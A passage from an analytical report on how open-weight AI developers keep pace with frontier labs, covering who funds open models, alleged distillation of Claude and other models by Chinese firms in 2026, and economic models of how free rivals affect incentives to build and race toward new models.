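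A follower should in principle be able to skip much of the leader's research. It can read papers, hire people who know the methods, or work with more confidence because someone else has shown that it can be done. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them with several times less computing power.

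Denain and Wu reasoned that if followers save in this way, they should spend less on experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their research and training compute than at OpenAI. MiniMax's share, 22.6 percent, fits this prediction, but Zhipu's, 12.3 percent, is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounted for about 40 percent of its estimated spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12 percent, though this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on those models. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the data are too limited to show how much followers save. They show that both Chinese companies still spent several times as much on other research and training compute as on final runs.

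Epoch AI doubts that copying a leader's methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. Leaders can also learn from followers, especially those that publish their work. Training on a leader's outputs, the subject of the next section, probably helps followers more, but Epoch guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it.

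The argument that clever followers will overtake richer rivals has a similar weakness. A shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek to find efficient methods, but testing whether a method works at scale takes many chips. The richest companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living.

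### Who pays for open models

Generic drug makers recover their costs by selling pills, so the supply of copies doesn't depend on generosity. But an open-weight developer has to compete with every other host of its model, so it needs funding from something other than hosting to pay for the next one.

Hardware sellers have the clearest motive to make models cheap. In *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, Gee (2026) compares Nvidia's $26 billion investment with Intel's move into motherboards in 1995. Intel wanted cheaper computers so that it would sell more processors, but it had about 85 percent of the processor market, so cutting processor prices would have cost it money on nearly every computer sold. Instead, it took about 15 percent of the motherboard market and charged little, which forced the other makers to cut their prices too. Nvidia could gain from cheap models in the same way,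 but it has no interest in a slowdown because it profits when the whole industry buys more chips.

Large companies can fund open models from their other businesses. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi all publish open-weight models, and Taboga points out that they can earn money from these models through cloud services, devices and existing customers. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms make money from cloud services, advertising, consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, and licence fees. Together the six earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

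Smaller laboratories publish weights largely to win users and a reputation, then try to sell access, subscriptions or custom work. Investors cover the costs that these sales don't. DeepSeek depended on the hedge fund that owns it until 2026, when, according to Gee, it first raised money from outsiders.

States mostly pay for models indirectly, as customers or through industrial policy, though some have funded them directly. Abu Dhabi's government funded the Falcon models, and Swiss public universities trained a model called Apertus on a national supercomputer. Falcon and Apertus were both well behind the best closed models of their time.

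| Who pays for the copy | How the payer recovers the cost | What could end the funding |
|---|---|---|
| Generic drug makers | Sales of the copy | A price below the cost of production |
| Linux's corporate contributors | Lower software costs, and sales of hardware, support and cloud services | Little, since others can carry on the work |
| Hardware sellers | Chip sales | Weak demand for chips, or pressure from large customers that sell closed models |
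| Cloud firms and conglomerates | Cloud services, devices, advertising | A decision that selling the model itself pays better |
| Laboratories seeking users | Subscriptions and paid access, with investors covering losses | Impatient investors |
| States | Security, prestige, independence from foreign suppliers | A change of policy or budget |

Linux also depends on companies with other interests, and programmers at firms such as Intel, Red Hat and Google now write much of it. But each company pays for a small part and shares the result. If one leaves, the others still have the source code and can continue the work. Open-weight developers cannot divide a training run this way, so each one pays for its own.

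Gee anticipates the objection that only a handful of organizations can afford a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. He replies that several large laboratories, working separately under different constraints and publishing what they learn, will explore more ideas than any one closed company can. That is a fair point about ideas, but it does less to solve the funding problem, because five laboratories with overlapping projects need five budgets. Having several laboratories does mean that open models would probably survive the loss of any one of them.

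### Meta and the next release

Meta shows how a funder's plans can change. It gave away its Llama models from 2023, and in his 2024 letter Zuckerberg presented this as a long-term strategy. Meta could afford this because it earns its money from advertising. According to Epoch AI, reports later emerged that the company had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favor of a closed one. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, but said it planned to offer open versions eventually. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model.

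Meta could not withdraw the models it had already released, so throughout those four months anyone could still download Llama 3.1 405B or run an existing copy. By 2026, however, that model was far behind the frontier. Its users could adapt it to new tasks, but they could not bring it up to the level of 2026 models without paying for most of the training themselves.

If a generic maker leaves the market, another company can make the same pill and the patient loses nothing. An open-weight model also keeps its abilities after its developer stops improving it. Those abilities may be enough for a task such as translation, but the model puts less and less competitive pressure on the newest closed models.

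Other companies have moved both towards and away from publishing their weights. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had favoured closed models but published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. By April 2026, Alibaba had shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. A closed developer that books its computing 18 months ahead therefore cannot know which rivals will still be publishing weights when its new model is ready. It would be unwise to assume that none will, since one strong release is enough to give the developer's customers an alternative.

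## Learning from a rival's outputs: distillation

MiniMax and Zhipu stay within months of the frontier with a small fraction of Anthropic's computing budget. American developers say this is partly because their Chinese rivals collect answers from American models and train on them. If so, a leader's spending also funds some of its followers' progress, which reduces the reward for leading. Followers would also need the leaders to keep releasing better models.

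### How a model learns from another model's answers

A developer sends prompts, such as programming problems or chemistry questions, to a strong model, the teacher. The developer stores the answers, usually discards the poor ones, and trains a weaker model, the student, on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. For each pair, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer a more likely response to that prompt. After enough examples, the student also answers new prompts of the same kind more like the teacher.

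Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small example of distillation in November 2024, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a developer can pay once for an expensive answer to a hard question and then reuse it.

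Developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually follows, and the teacher model can write practice problems for it or grade the student's attempts.

Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* notes that American firms commonly use the same methods to train open-weight models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

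People often lump distillation together with other ways a follower can learn from a leader. If a developer has published its model's weights, a follower can download the model and continue training it. A follower can read a paper and apply the method, as many laboratories did with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek published. It can also work out a method once it knows that something is possible, as several companies did with reasoning models after o1. Unlike papers and rediscovery, which provide only a method, distillation gives the follower training data but little information about how the leader built the teacher model.

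### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI said in early 2025 that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models. In a letter to a US House committee dated 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, as Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. Eleven days later Anthropic published the most detailed accusation so far, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train a competitor without permission.

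According to Anthropic, the three companies concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as programming and using software tools. It said that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. It also said that, during its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The figures Anthropic reported grew during the year. In June it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September it accused seven Chinese laboratories, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of them.

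| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

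Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5. On 8 September three US agencies named six firms in a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

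DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot did not respond publicly to the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The expert interviewed for the article, Tian Feng, called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound".

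Some of this is well established. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found universities and companies openly describing how they had trained on American models' outputs. Alibaba researchers, for example, wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for small Qwen models. The fraudulent accounts and the number of exchanges remain allegations. Anthropic attributed the traffic using its own records, which outsiders cannot check, with some corroboration from other companies. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary use, since the agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool for internal software development.

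The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after V3 and R1 first appeared. DeepSeek may have used these two models for later updates, but it could not have used them to train the original releases.

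### Whether it is legal

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters notes. But if a company opens accounts under false pretences or breaks a supplier's terms, the supplier can close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, though a judgment against a company in China would be hard to enforce. Copyright is probably a weak basis for a claim, because US law does not protect machine-written text that has no human author. American developers are also awkward plaintiffs. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people have accused these American companies of training on other people's work without permission.

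American officials prefer to speak of intellectual-property theft. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The same month, US officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against theft, but committed to nothing concrete. In September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Up to mid-November the American response to distillation seems to have been mainly warnings.

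Lambert says in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with the engineer Florian Brand, that Ben Thompson of Stratechery wants to make it illegal for a developer's terms to forbid distillation. American companies could then legally distill their rivals' models, which they accuse Chinese companies of doing.

### How much of the short lag it explains

Nobody has directly measured how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Taboga calls its effectiveness and cost unresolved, and the agencies published no estimate. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

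The best numerical evidence is indirect. Epoch AI looked at what happened when DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers.

| Model | Active parameters | Hard competition maths (AIME) | Easier competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
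| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on easier maths but lost most of it on harder maths. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only by several times on GPQA. The saving on one test is therefore a poor guide to the saving for a general-purpose model. Epoch also looked at Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods and needed a sixth as many tokens as comparable models. From such cases, it guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times across a broad range of skills.

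A severalfold saving can be converted very roughly into months. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a follower that saves a factor *k* gains

log k / log g

years. If *g* is 10, a threefold saving is worth nearly six months and a fivefold saving more than eight. Without distillation, a follower now six months behind would then be about a year behind. This treats capability as depending only on effective compute, and the tenfold growth is an assumption, so it probably shows no more than that the effect could be as large as the lag itself.

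Lambert's estimate is much lower. He thinks distillation gains a follower "a few months on a specific domain", and that it matters less as followers approach the frontier and spend more of their effort on reinforcement learning. Brand agrees. He said some open models call themselves Claude because they pick up their mannerisms during supervised fine-tuning, but he thinks their strongest abilities come later, when they learn from their own attempts.

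Thompson argued the opposite, that distillation helps more as reinforcement learning grows, because followers can have the strongest American models grade their student models' attempts. Lambert replied that this would be far too expensive and slow, since a large final run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts. If each attempt is 100,000 tokens long, having Claude Fable 5 read them all at its list price of $10 per million tokens would cost $20 million to $40 million. That would be a heavy expense for a company like MiniMax, which spent $142 million on all its research and training compute in nine months of 2025, but it could perhaps afford it. A follower might also do just as well with a cheaper grader of its own.

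Anthropic's figures do not settle the argument. The 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek in February would cover less than one percent of a run that size. The 12 million it reported for two weeks in July are closer to the right scale. But Anthropic said that DeepSeek and Moonshot were by then passing live customer conversations to Claude and training on its replies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That sounds more like using Claude to supply examples than to grade answers.

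The amount of data does not seem to be the bottleneck. Epoch says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. It is less clear what makes a good teacher. Lambert says that researchers have repeatedly tried stronger teachers to improve the best open collections of reasoning examples, and have not found that the strongest model teaches best. One leading collection still relies on QwQ-32B, which is old by 2026 standards.

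Claude Fable 5's answers could have had only a limited role in training Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used those answers only in the last weeks of training, after it had built most of the model. Moonshot would have had much longer to use answers from earlier Claude models, several of which the agencies also list.

### Why imitation weakens over long tasks

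Suppose a student departs from what its teacher would have done with probability *e* at each step. The chance of at least one departure over *T* steps is

1 − (1 − e)^T.

If a student model has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of making at least one error is about 10 percent in a 10-step task and 63 percent in a 100-step task. To bring the 100-step figure down to 10 percent, the student would have to cut its error rate to about 0.1 percent per step.

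The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of a departure and that earlier steps do not affect later ones, neither of which is quite true. Errors tend to cluster in the hardest tasks, so a larger share of tasks is error-free than the formula predicts. A departure may also be harmless, or the student may recover from it.

But a student that has only seen its teacher's work may not know how to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher rarely makes them and its answers rarely show how to fix them. In the worst case the student never recovers, and it wastes the step where it makes its first mistake and every step after that. With a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step, it then wastes an average of about half a step in a 10-step task and about 37 steps in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long produces about seventy times the waste.

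The usual remedy is practice through reinforcement learning, in which the student trains on its own attempts and can learn to correct its mistakes. This is one reason to believe Lambert's claim that followers still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. Epoch agrees that distillation is unlikely to fully explain how followers' models learned to reason. It warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, which fits the longer lags on private tests.

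### Hidden reasoning and missing subjects

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. This reasoning can include false starts and corrections, which makes it more useful for training another model than the answer alone. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning, which was unusual in January 2025, while closed developers mostly hide their models' full reasoning. According to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers.

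Anthropic made those transcripts harder to obtain in 2026. Its October post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), reports early evidence that distillers are harvesting 90 to 99 percent less data. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens they extracted. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they can include only the extraction it detects. Anthropic says the protection meant turning away significant revenue, and that the system wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests.

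A student model also learns little about tasks its teacher refuses to do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this to explain why K3 did well on general tests but scored only 32.2 percent on building working attacks, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models. Anthropic's public models block advanced requests of this kind, so Claude's answers would contain few examples for K3 to learn from. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so they measured skills that customers rarely see.

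The explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less work into hacking skills. Open models don't have to stay weak at hacking. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's browser test a month after K3's results. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the hacking skills of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3, so refusals evidently did not block all of this material.

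### Compared with generic drugs and Unix

A generic maker also relies on work that someone else paid for, but it has a legal right to use the originator's trials, and the originator cannot withdraw them. Some originators tried to obstruct generics by refusing to sell the samples needed for testing, and in 2019 Congress gave generic makers the right to sue to get them.

Unlike a generic-drug maker, a distiller has no waiting period and no right of access. It can start learning from a model on release day, but the leader can cut it off once it detects the distillation. The leader can also feed it misleading data: the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A drug company could not legally do the same to the trial results that generic makers rely on.

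Programmers who rewrote Unix worked from a published description of what the system had to do. They needed nothing more from AT&T, and the description would have stayed in print even if every Unix seller had closed. Distillation is more like the work on Wine, whose programmers often had to infer how Windows behaved. But they could run Windows on their own machines, while a distiller has to keep querying the leader's servers.

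### If the leader slows down or holds back

If the leading developers released nothing for a year, a follower that relied entirely on distillation would catch up with their last models and then run out of better answers to learn from. Of the followers' strategies, Epoch considers faster innovation the only one that offers a chance of overtaking the leaders, while distillation and copying the leaders' methods mainly help followers catch up. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who used o1's answers similarly warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

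Linux does not suggest this kind of dependence, since its programmers kept improving it after most commercial versions of Unix had faded. Generic drugs are partly similar, because generic makers would run out of new drugs to copy if originators stopped inventing them. But a drug company has to sell a drug to earn money from it, and copies can eventually follow. An AI developer can keep its best model for its own research or sell it only to chosen customers. Brand expects the very best models to become less accessible, as Anthropic's Mythos already is.

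Withholding the best model might not hurt followers much. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says that only one of the distillation cases it disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. In the other cases, distillers used weaker Claude models. However, Anthropic did not release Fable until June 2026, so distillers had less than three months of that period to learn from it.

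Followers also do a lot of their own research. DeepSeek published GRPO and MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs when it runs, and other laboratories have learned from both. MiniMax and Zhipu spend heavily on research compute, which would make little sense if they were only copying answers. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on some programming and office tasks, which would be difficult through imitation alone. Lambert and Brand add that anyone can train on the answers of GLM or K3, but that this has not been enough for everyone else to catch up.

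ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be the closest thing to a comparison case. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance still became one of China's leading AI developers. But it is far richer than Moonshot or MiniMax, so its success is weak evidence of how a smaller company would manage without distillation.

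Followers can depend on leaders even without distilling their models. Lambert asked why Chinese laboratories seem to get more from their money, and an engineer at Moonshot replied that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. Epoch points out that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the first reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had far more computing power than their followers. If the leaders slowed, followers would probably slow too, but those with their own research would not stop.

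Anthropic's new defences may partly test how much followers depend on distillation. If the defences work as well as Anthropic claims, and other American developers adopt similar ones, models that followers begin training after October 2026 will learn much less from the leaders' reasoning. Those models should start to appear in 2027. If they lag the leaders by no more than earlier models did, distillation was probably never the main reason followers kept up. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because the United States also tightened its limits on China's access to chips in November.

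## Whether a free rival weakens the reason to build the next model

Open-weight developers trail the frontier by months and spend a fraction of the leaders' budgets, so a closed developer has to expect a free version of whatever it sells. This lowers the revenue from any one model. But a developer deciding whether to build its next model compares what it would earn with and without that model, and a free rival lowers both. Economic models of this decision differ on which falls further.

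### What an upgrade earns

The simplest calculation is in Taylor's *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*. Let f(x) be the value in dollars that a customer gets each day from a model that cost x to train. If an open-weight model that cost x is free, the customer will pay at most f(y) − f(x) a day for a better closed model that cost y. With n identical customers over m days, the closed developer earns

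nm(f(y) − f(x)).

The better the free model, the less the developer earns. Now suppose the developer already has y and could build z, which is better still. The upgrade would add

nm(f(z) − f(x)) − nm(f(y) − f(x)) = nm(f(z) − f(y)).

The free model x doesn't affect the developer's decision to upgrade, because it reduces the developer's revenue by the same amount with or without the upgrade.

The answer changes if the developer expects a better open model, x′, to appear during the period. Suppose the period is a year and a million customers each value x at $1 a day, y at $2 and z at $4. If no new open model appears, the developer can sell y for $1 a day and earn $365 million, or build z, sell it for $3 a day and earn $1,095 million. The upgrade is worth the difference, $730 million.

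Now suppose an open model worth $2.50 a day arrives on day 120. Without the upgrade, the developer earns $120 million in the first 120 days and nothing afterwards, because the free model is better than y. With the upgrade, it earns $3 a day from each customer for 120 days and $1.50 a day for the remaining 245, for a total of $727.5 million. The gain from upgrading is $607.5 million.

| Daily value of the best open model from day 120 | Revenue without the upgrade | Revenue with the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
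|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (no new release) | $365 million | $1,095 million | $730 million |
| $2 (as good as y) | $120 million | $850 million | $730 million |
| $2.50 | $120 million | $727.5 million | $607.5 million |
| $3.50 | $120 million | $482.5 million | $362.5 million |
| $4 (as good as z) | $120 million | $360 million | $240 million |

An open model that only matches y eliminates two-thirds of what the developer would earn without upgrading, but it doesn't change the gain from upgrading. That gain falls only to the extent that the open model is better than the developer's current model. In the $2.50 case, it falls by 50 cents a day for each of a million customers over 245 days, or $122.5 million.

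In the last row, an open model matches z four months (120 days) after z's release, so the upgrade is worth a third of what it would be without the new open model. It could be worth less if followers need the leader's new model to learn from. If the open model would stay at $1 unless the developer built z, the developer would earn $365 million by not upgrading and $360 million by upgrading. This is an extreme case, because followers do some of their own research, but it is the one in which distillation slows the leader most.

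Whether the expected open model changes the developer's decision depends on the cost of z. If z costs $650 million, the developer will build it if it expects no new open model, but not if it expects the $2.50 one. If z costs $500 million, the developer will build it in both cases.

Total profit also matters, because it affects whether the company survives. Suppose z costs $600 million and the company also spends $200 million a year on staff and other costs. With no new open model, it makes $295 million in profit if it upgrades. With the $2.50 model, it loses $72.5 million if it upgrades and $80 million if it doesn't. Upgrading is still the better choice, but investors who foresee the loss may prefer to close the company. A free rival can therefore drive some developers out without slowing the rest much.

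Taylor concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. This follows from Taylor's assumptions, the most important of which is that there is only one closed developer. Taylor defends that assumption by noting that equal competitors would undercut each other until price approached zero, which would also discourage training, and that in practice developers avoid this by specializing. The calculation also leaves out running costs and assumes that customers switch as soon as a free model is as good, though many did not in 2025. Taylor lists other omissions, including prestige, recruitment, uncertainty about open releases, and how open models help people train closed ones.

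### Developers who do not maximize profit

Some commenters who expected free models to speed up the race doubted that developers weigh gains this way. In the example, a small error could lead an overconfident founder to build z at a loss. If z costs $650 million and a $2.50 open model is coming, building z loses money. But a founder who thinks z will be worth $4.50 a day instead of $4 will expect a gain of $790 million, more than z costs, and build it.

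Another commenter argued that the fear of being overtaken by a free model would make developers release sooner. In the example, revenue without an upgrade falls from $365 million to $120 million. This drop does not matter to a company that cares only about the gain from upgrading, but it matters a great deal to one that must earn, say, $300 million a year to meet its commitments. For that company, y brings in enough while the open model is worth $1, but once the $2.50 model is on its way, only z will.

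In one economic version of this argument, managers care more about keeping the firm alive, and so keeping their jobs, than about its profit. Competition makes them work harder, unless they care enough about money. This mechanism seems plausible for AI developers that book computing capacity a year or more ahead, since they owe the payments even if their prices fall.

In a further reply, a commenter imagined a developer that would rather not push capabilities forward as fast as it can. Without open competition, it can take its time and profit from its current models, but with open competition it has to keep moving. Taylor answered that if the developer's reluctance grows in proportion to its lead over the open model, this only scales down its revenue, and the conclusion stands. The commenter agreed that the argument works only if the developer's preferences change sharply at some point. The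 minimum income in the example is such a point, so this objection and the fear of being overtaken should probably be read as one argument, which is good for companies with heavy fixed commitments but weak for those that could afford to wait.

### When the leaders are level

If there are two closed developers, a free model can increase the gain from upgrading even when both care only about profit. Suppose both sell y, worth $2 a day, and the free model is worth $1. If they avoid a price war, each charges $1, serves half a million customers and earns $182.5 million a year. If one of them then builds z, the other will cut the price of y almost to nothing rather than lose all its customers. The developer of z can therefore charge only the $2 difference between z and y, which earns it $730 million a year, $547.5 million more than before.

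Now suppose an open model as good as y is available from the first day, so neither developer can charge anything for y. The developer of z still earns $730 million, because it was already competing with an almost free y. The upgrade is now worth the full $730 million, a third more than before. A better open model reduces this gain, which is back to $547.5 million if the open model is worth $2.50 a day to a user and falls further if it is worth more.

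Economists call this the escape-competition effect. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built the best-known model of it. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A firm that is one step ahead earns a profit π, and the firm behind earns nothing. Level firms each earn a fraction ε of π, which is one half if they collude perfectly and zero if they fight on price. The firm behind catches up at a rate h even if it does no research, because it can copy. A level firm's research rate, meaning the rate at which it makes advances, is

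a = √(h² + 2(1 − ε)π) − h,

and the research rate of the firm behind is

b = √(h² + a² + 2π) − h − a.

Fiercer competition lowers ε. Firms that are level with each other then do more research, because they have more to gain by getting ahead. A firm that has fallen behind does less, because catching up would only bring it into a price war. Aghion and colleagues call this second response the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought large profits pay for innovation.

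The table uses π = 0.5 and h = 0.3, which are arbitrary values.

| Share of the leader's profit that each level firm earns | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research rate of a level firm | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Research rate of a firm one step behind | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| All advances in the industry, including copying | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |

In the example with y and z, the level developers each earned a quarter of what the winner would earn. The free model reduced this to zero, which is a move from the middle column to the right-hand one. Each level developer does about a fifth more research, but the industry advances slightly more slowly because it spends more of its time with one firm ahead and the other discouraged. As competition increases, total innovation rises and then falls, a pattern economists call an inverted U.

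Aghion and colleagues found the same curve in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profits were relative to sales. To check that competition was the cause, they used privatizations, European trade reforms and competition rulings, which changed competition in some industries and not others. Innovation peaked where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5 percent of sales. Industries whose firms were technologically close innovated more at every level of competition. The curve had the same shape when they used research spending instead of patents, but many firms did not report their spending, and the result was not statistically significant.

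The data are a poor guide to where AI lies on the curve. A company such as Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the first half of 2026 while charging customers several times what it cost to serve them, would count as more than perfectly competitive on this measure. The model also assumes that a leader does no research while it is ahead, because its rival would automatically copy its previous step, but frontier developers do research even when they lead.

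The theory still helps sort developers by position. The leading closed developers were nearly level in early 2026, and escape competition is strongest between level rivals. A free model has this effect on them only if it lags little behind what they sell now. A developer whose next model would only match something free has little reason to build it.

Free models also make catching up easier, which corresponds to a higher h in the model. If h rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the right-hand column, each level firm's research rate falls from 0.74 to 0.62. But the frontier advances faster, at a rate of 0.43 instead of 0.40, because firms spend more time level with each other and level firms are the ones that push the frontier forward.

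### A race for one large prize

Taylor and Aghion both treat the reward for a better model as a stream of sales. Some people expect a much larger, one-time reward for being first. Gan (2026) models that kind of race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper from November, where the developers' objectives don't include prices or sales.

In the paper, three equal developers pass through a dangerous period. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing to use for making models more capable. Faster progress raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies, partly because it leaves less time for safety research. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of a commercial prize.

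A developer will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly rates at which a catastrophe could occur. The reduction has to be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a developer values a payoff that comes a month later), κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is now the prize's share of everything the companies stand to own at the end. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is about 8.3 percent for each month. If all three slowed together, 0.25 percent would be enough. The figure for a single developer is higher because it bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and because it loses ground to rivals that keep going.

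| Case | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, with the prize a third as large | 8% | about 29 months | 49% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| All findings published at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

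These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan first picked the 50 percent share, then set κ so that racing developers would choose it. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that period were shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ would produce a 50 percent share. The 0.06 percent is so low because, once the contest is gone, a developer's only reason to hurry is a discount rate of 3 percent a year. A company that also earned money from better models would do much more research.

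The second row supports the claim that a smaller prize means less racing. In Gan's baseline, the prize is three times as large as the rest of each company's value. If the prize shrinks to the same size as the rest, research falls from 50 percent of computing to 8 percent.

However, a free rival may strengthen the reason to race, because it mostly threatens ordinary income from selling models, which this paper counts in the rest of the company's value and not in the prize for leadership. If the rest of that value halved while the prize stayed the same, π would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67. The required reduction in danger would rise to about 10.8 percent a month, slightly more than in the case with four developers, so by the same formula the three would race at the 95 percent limit. Developers chase the prize harder when they have less else to lose. Whether free models slow a race of this kind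 therefore depends on whether they reduce the value of leading by more than they reduce the value of being in business.

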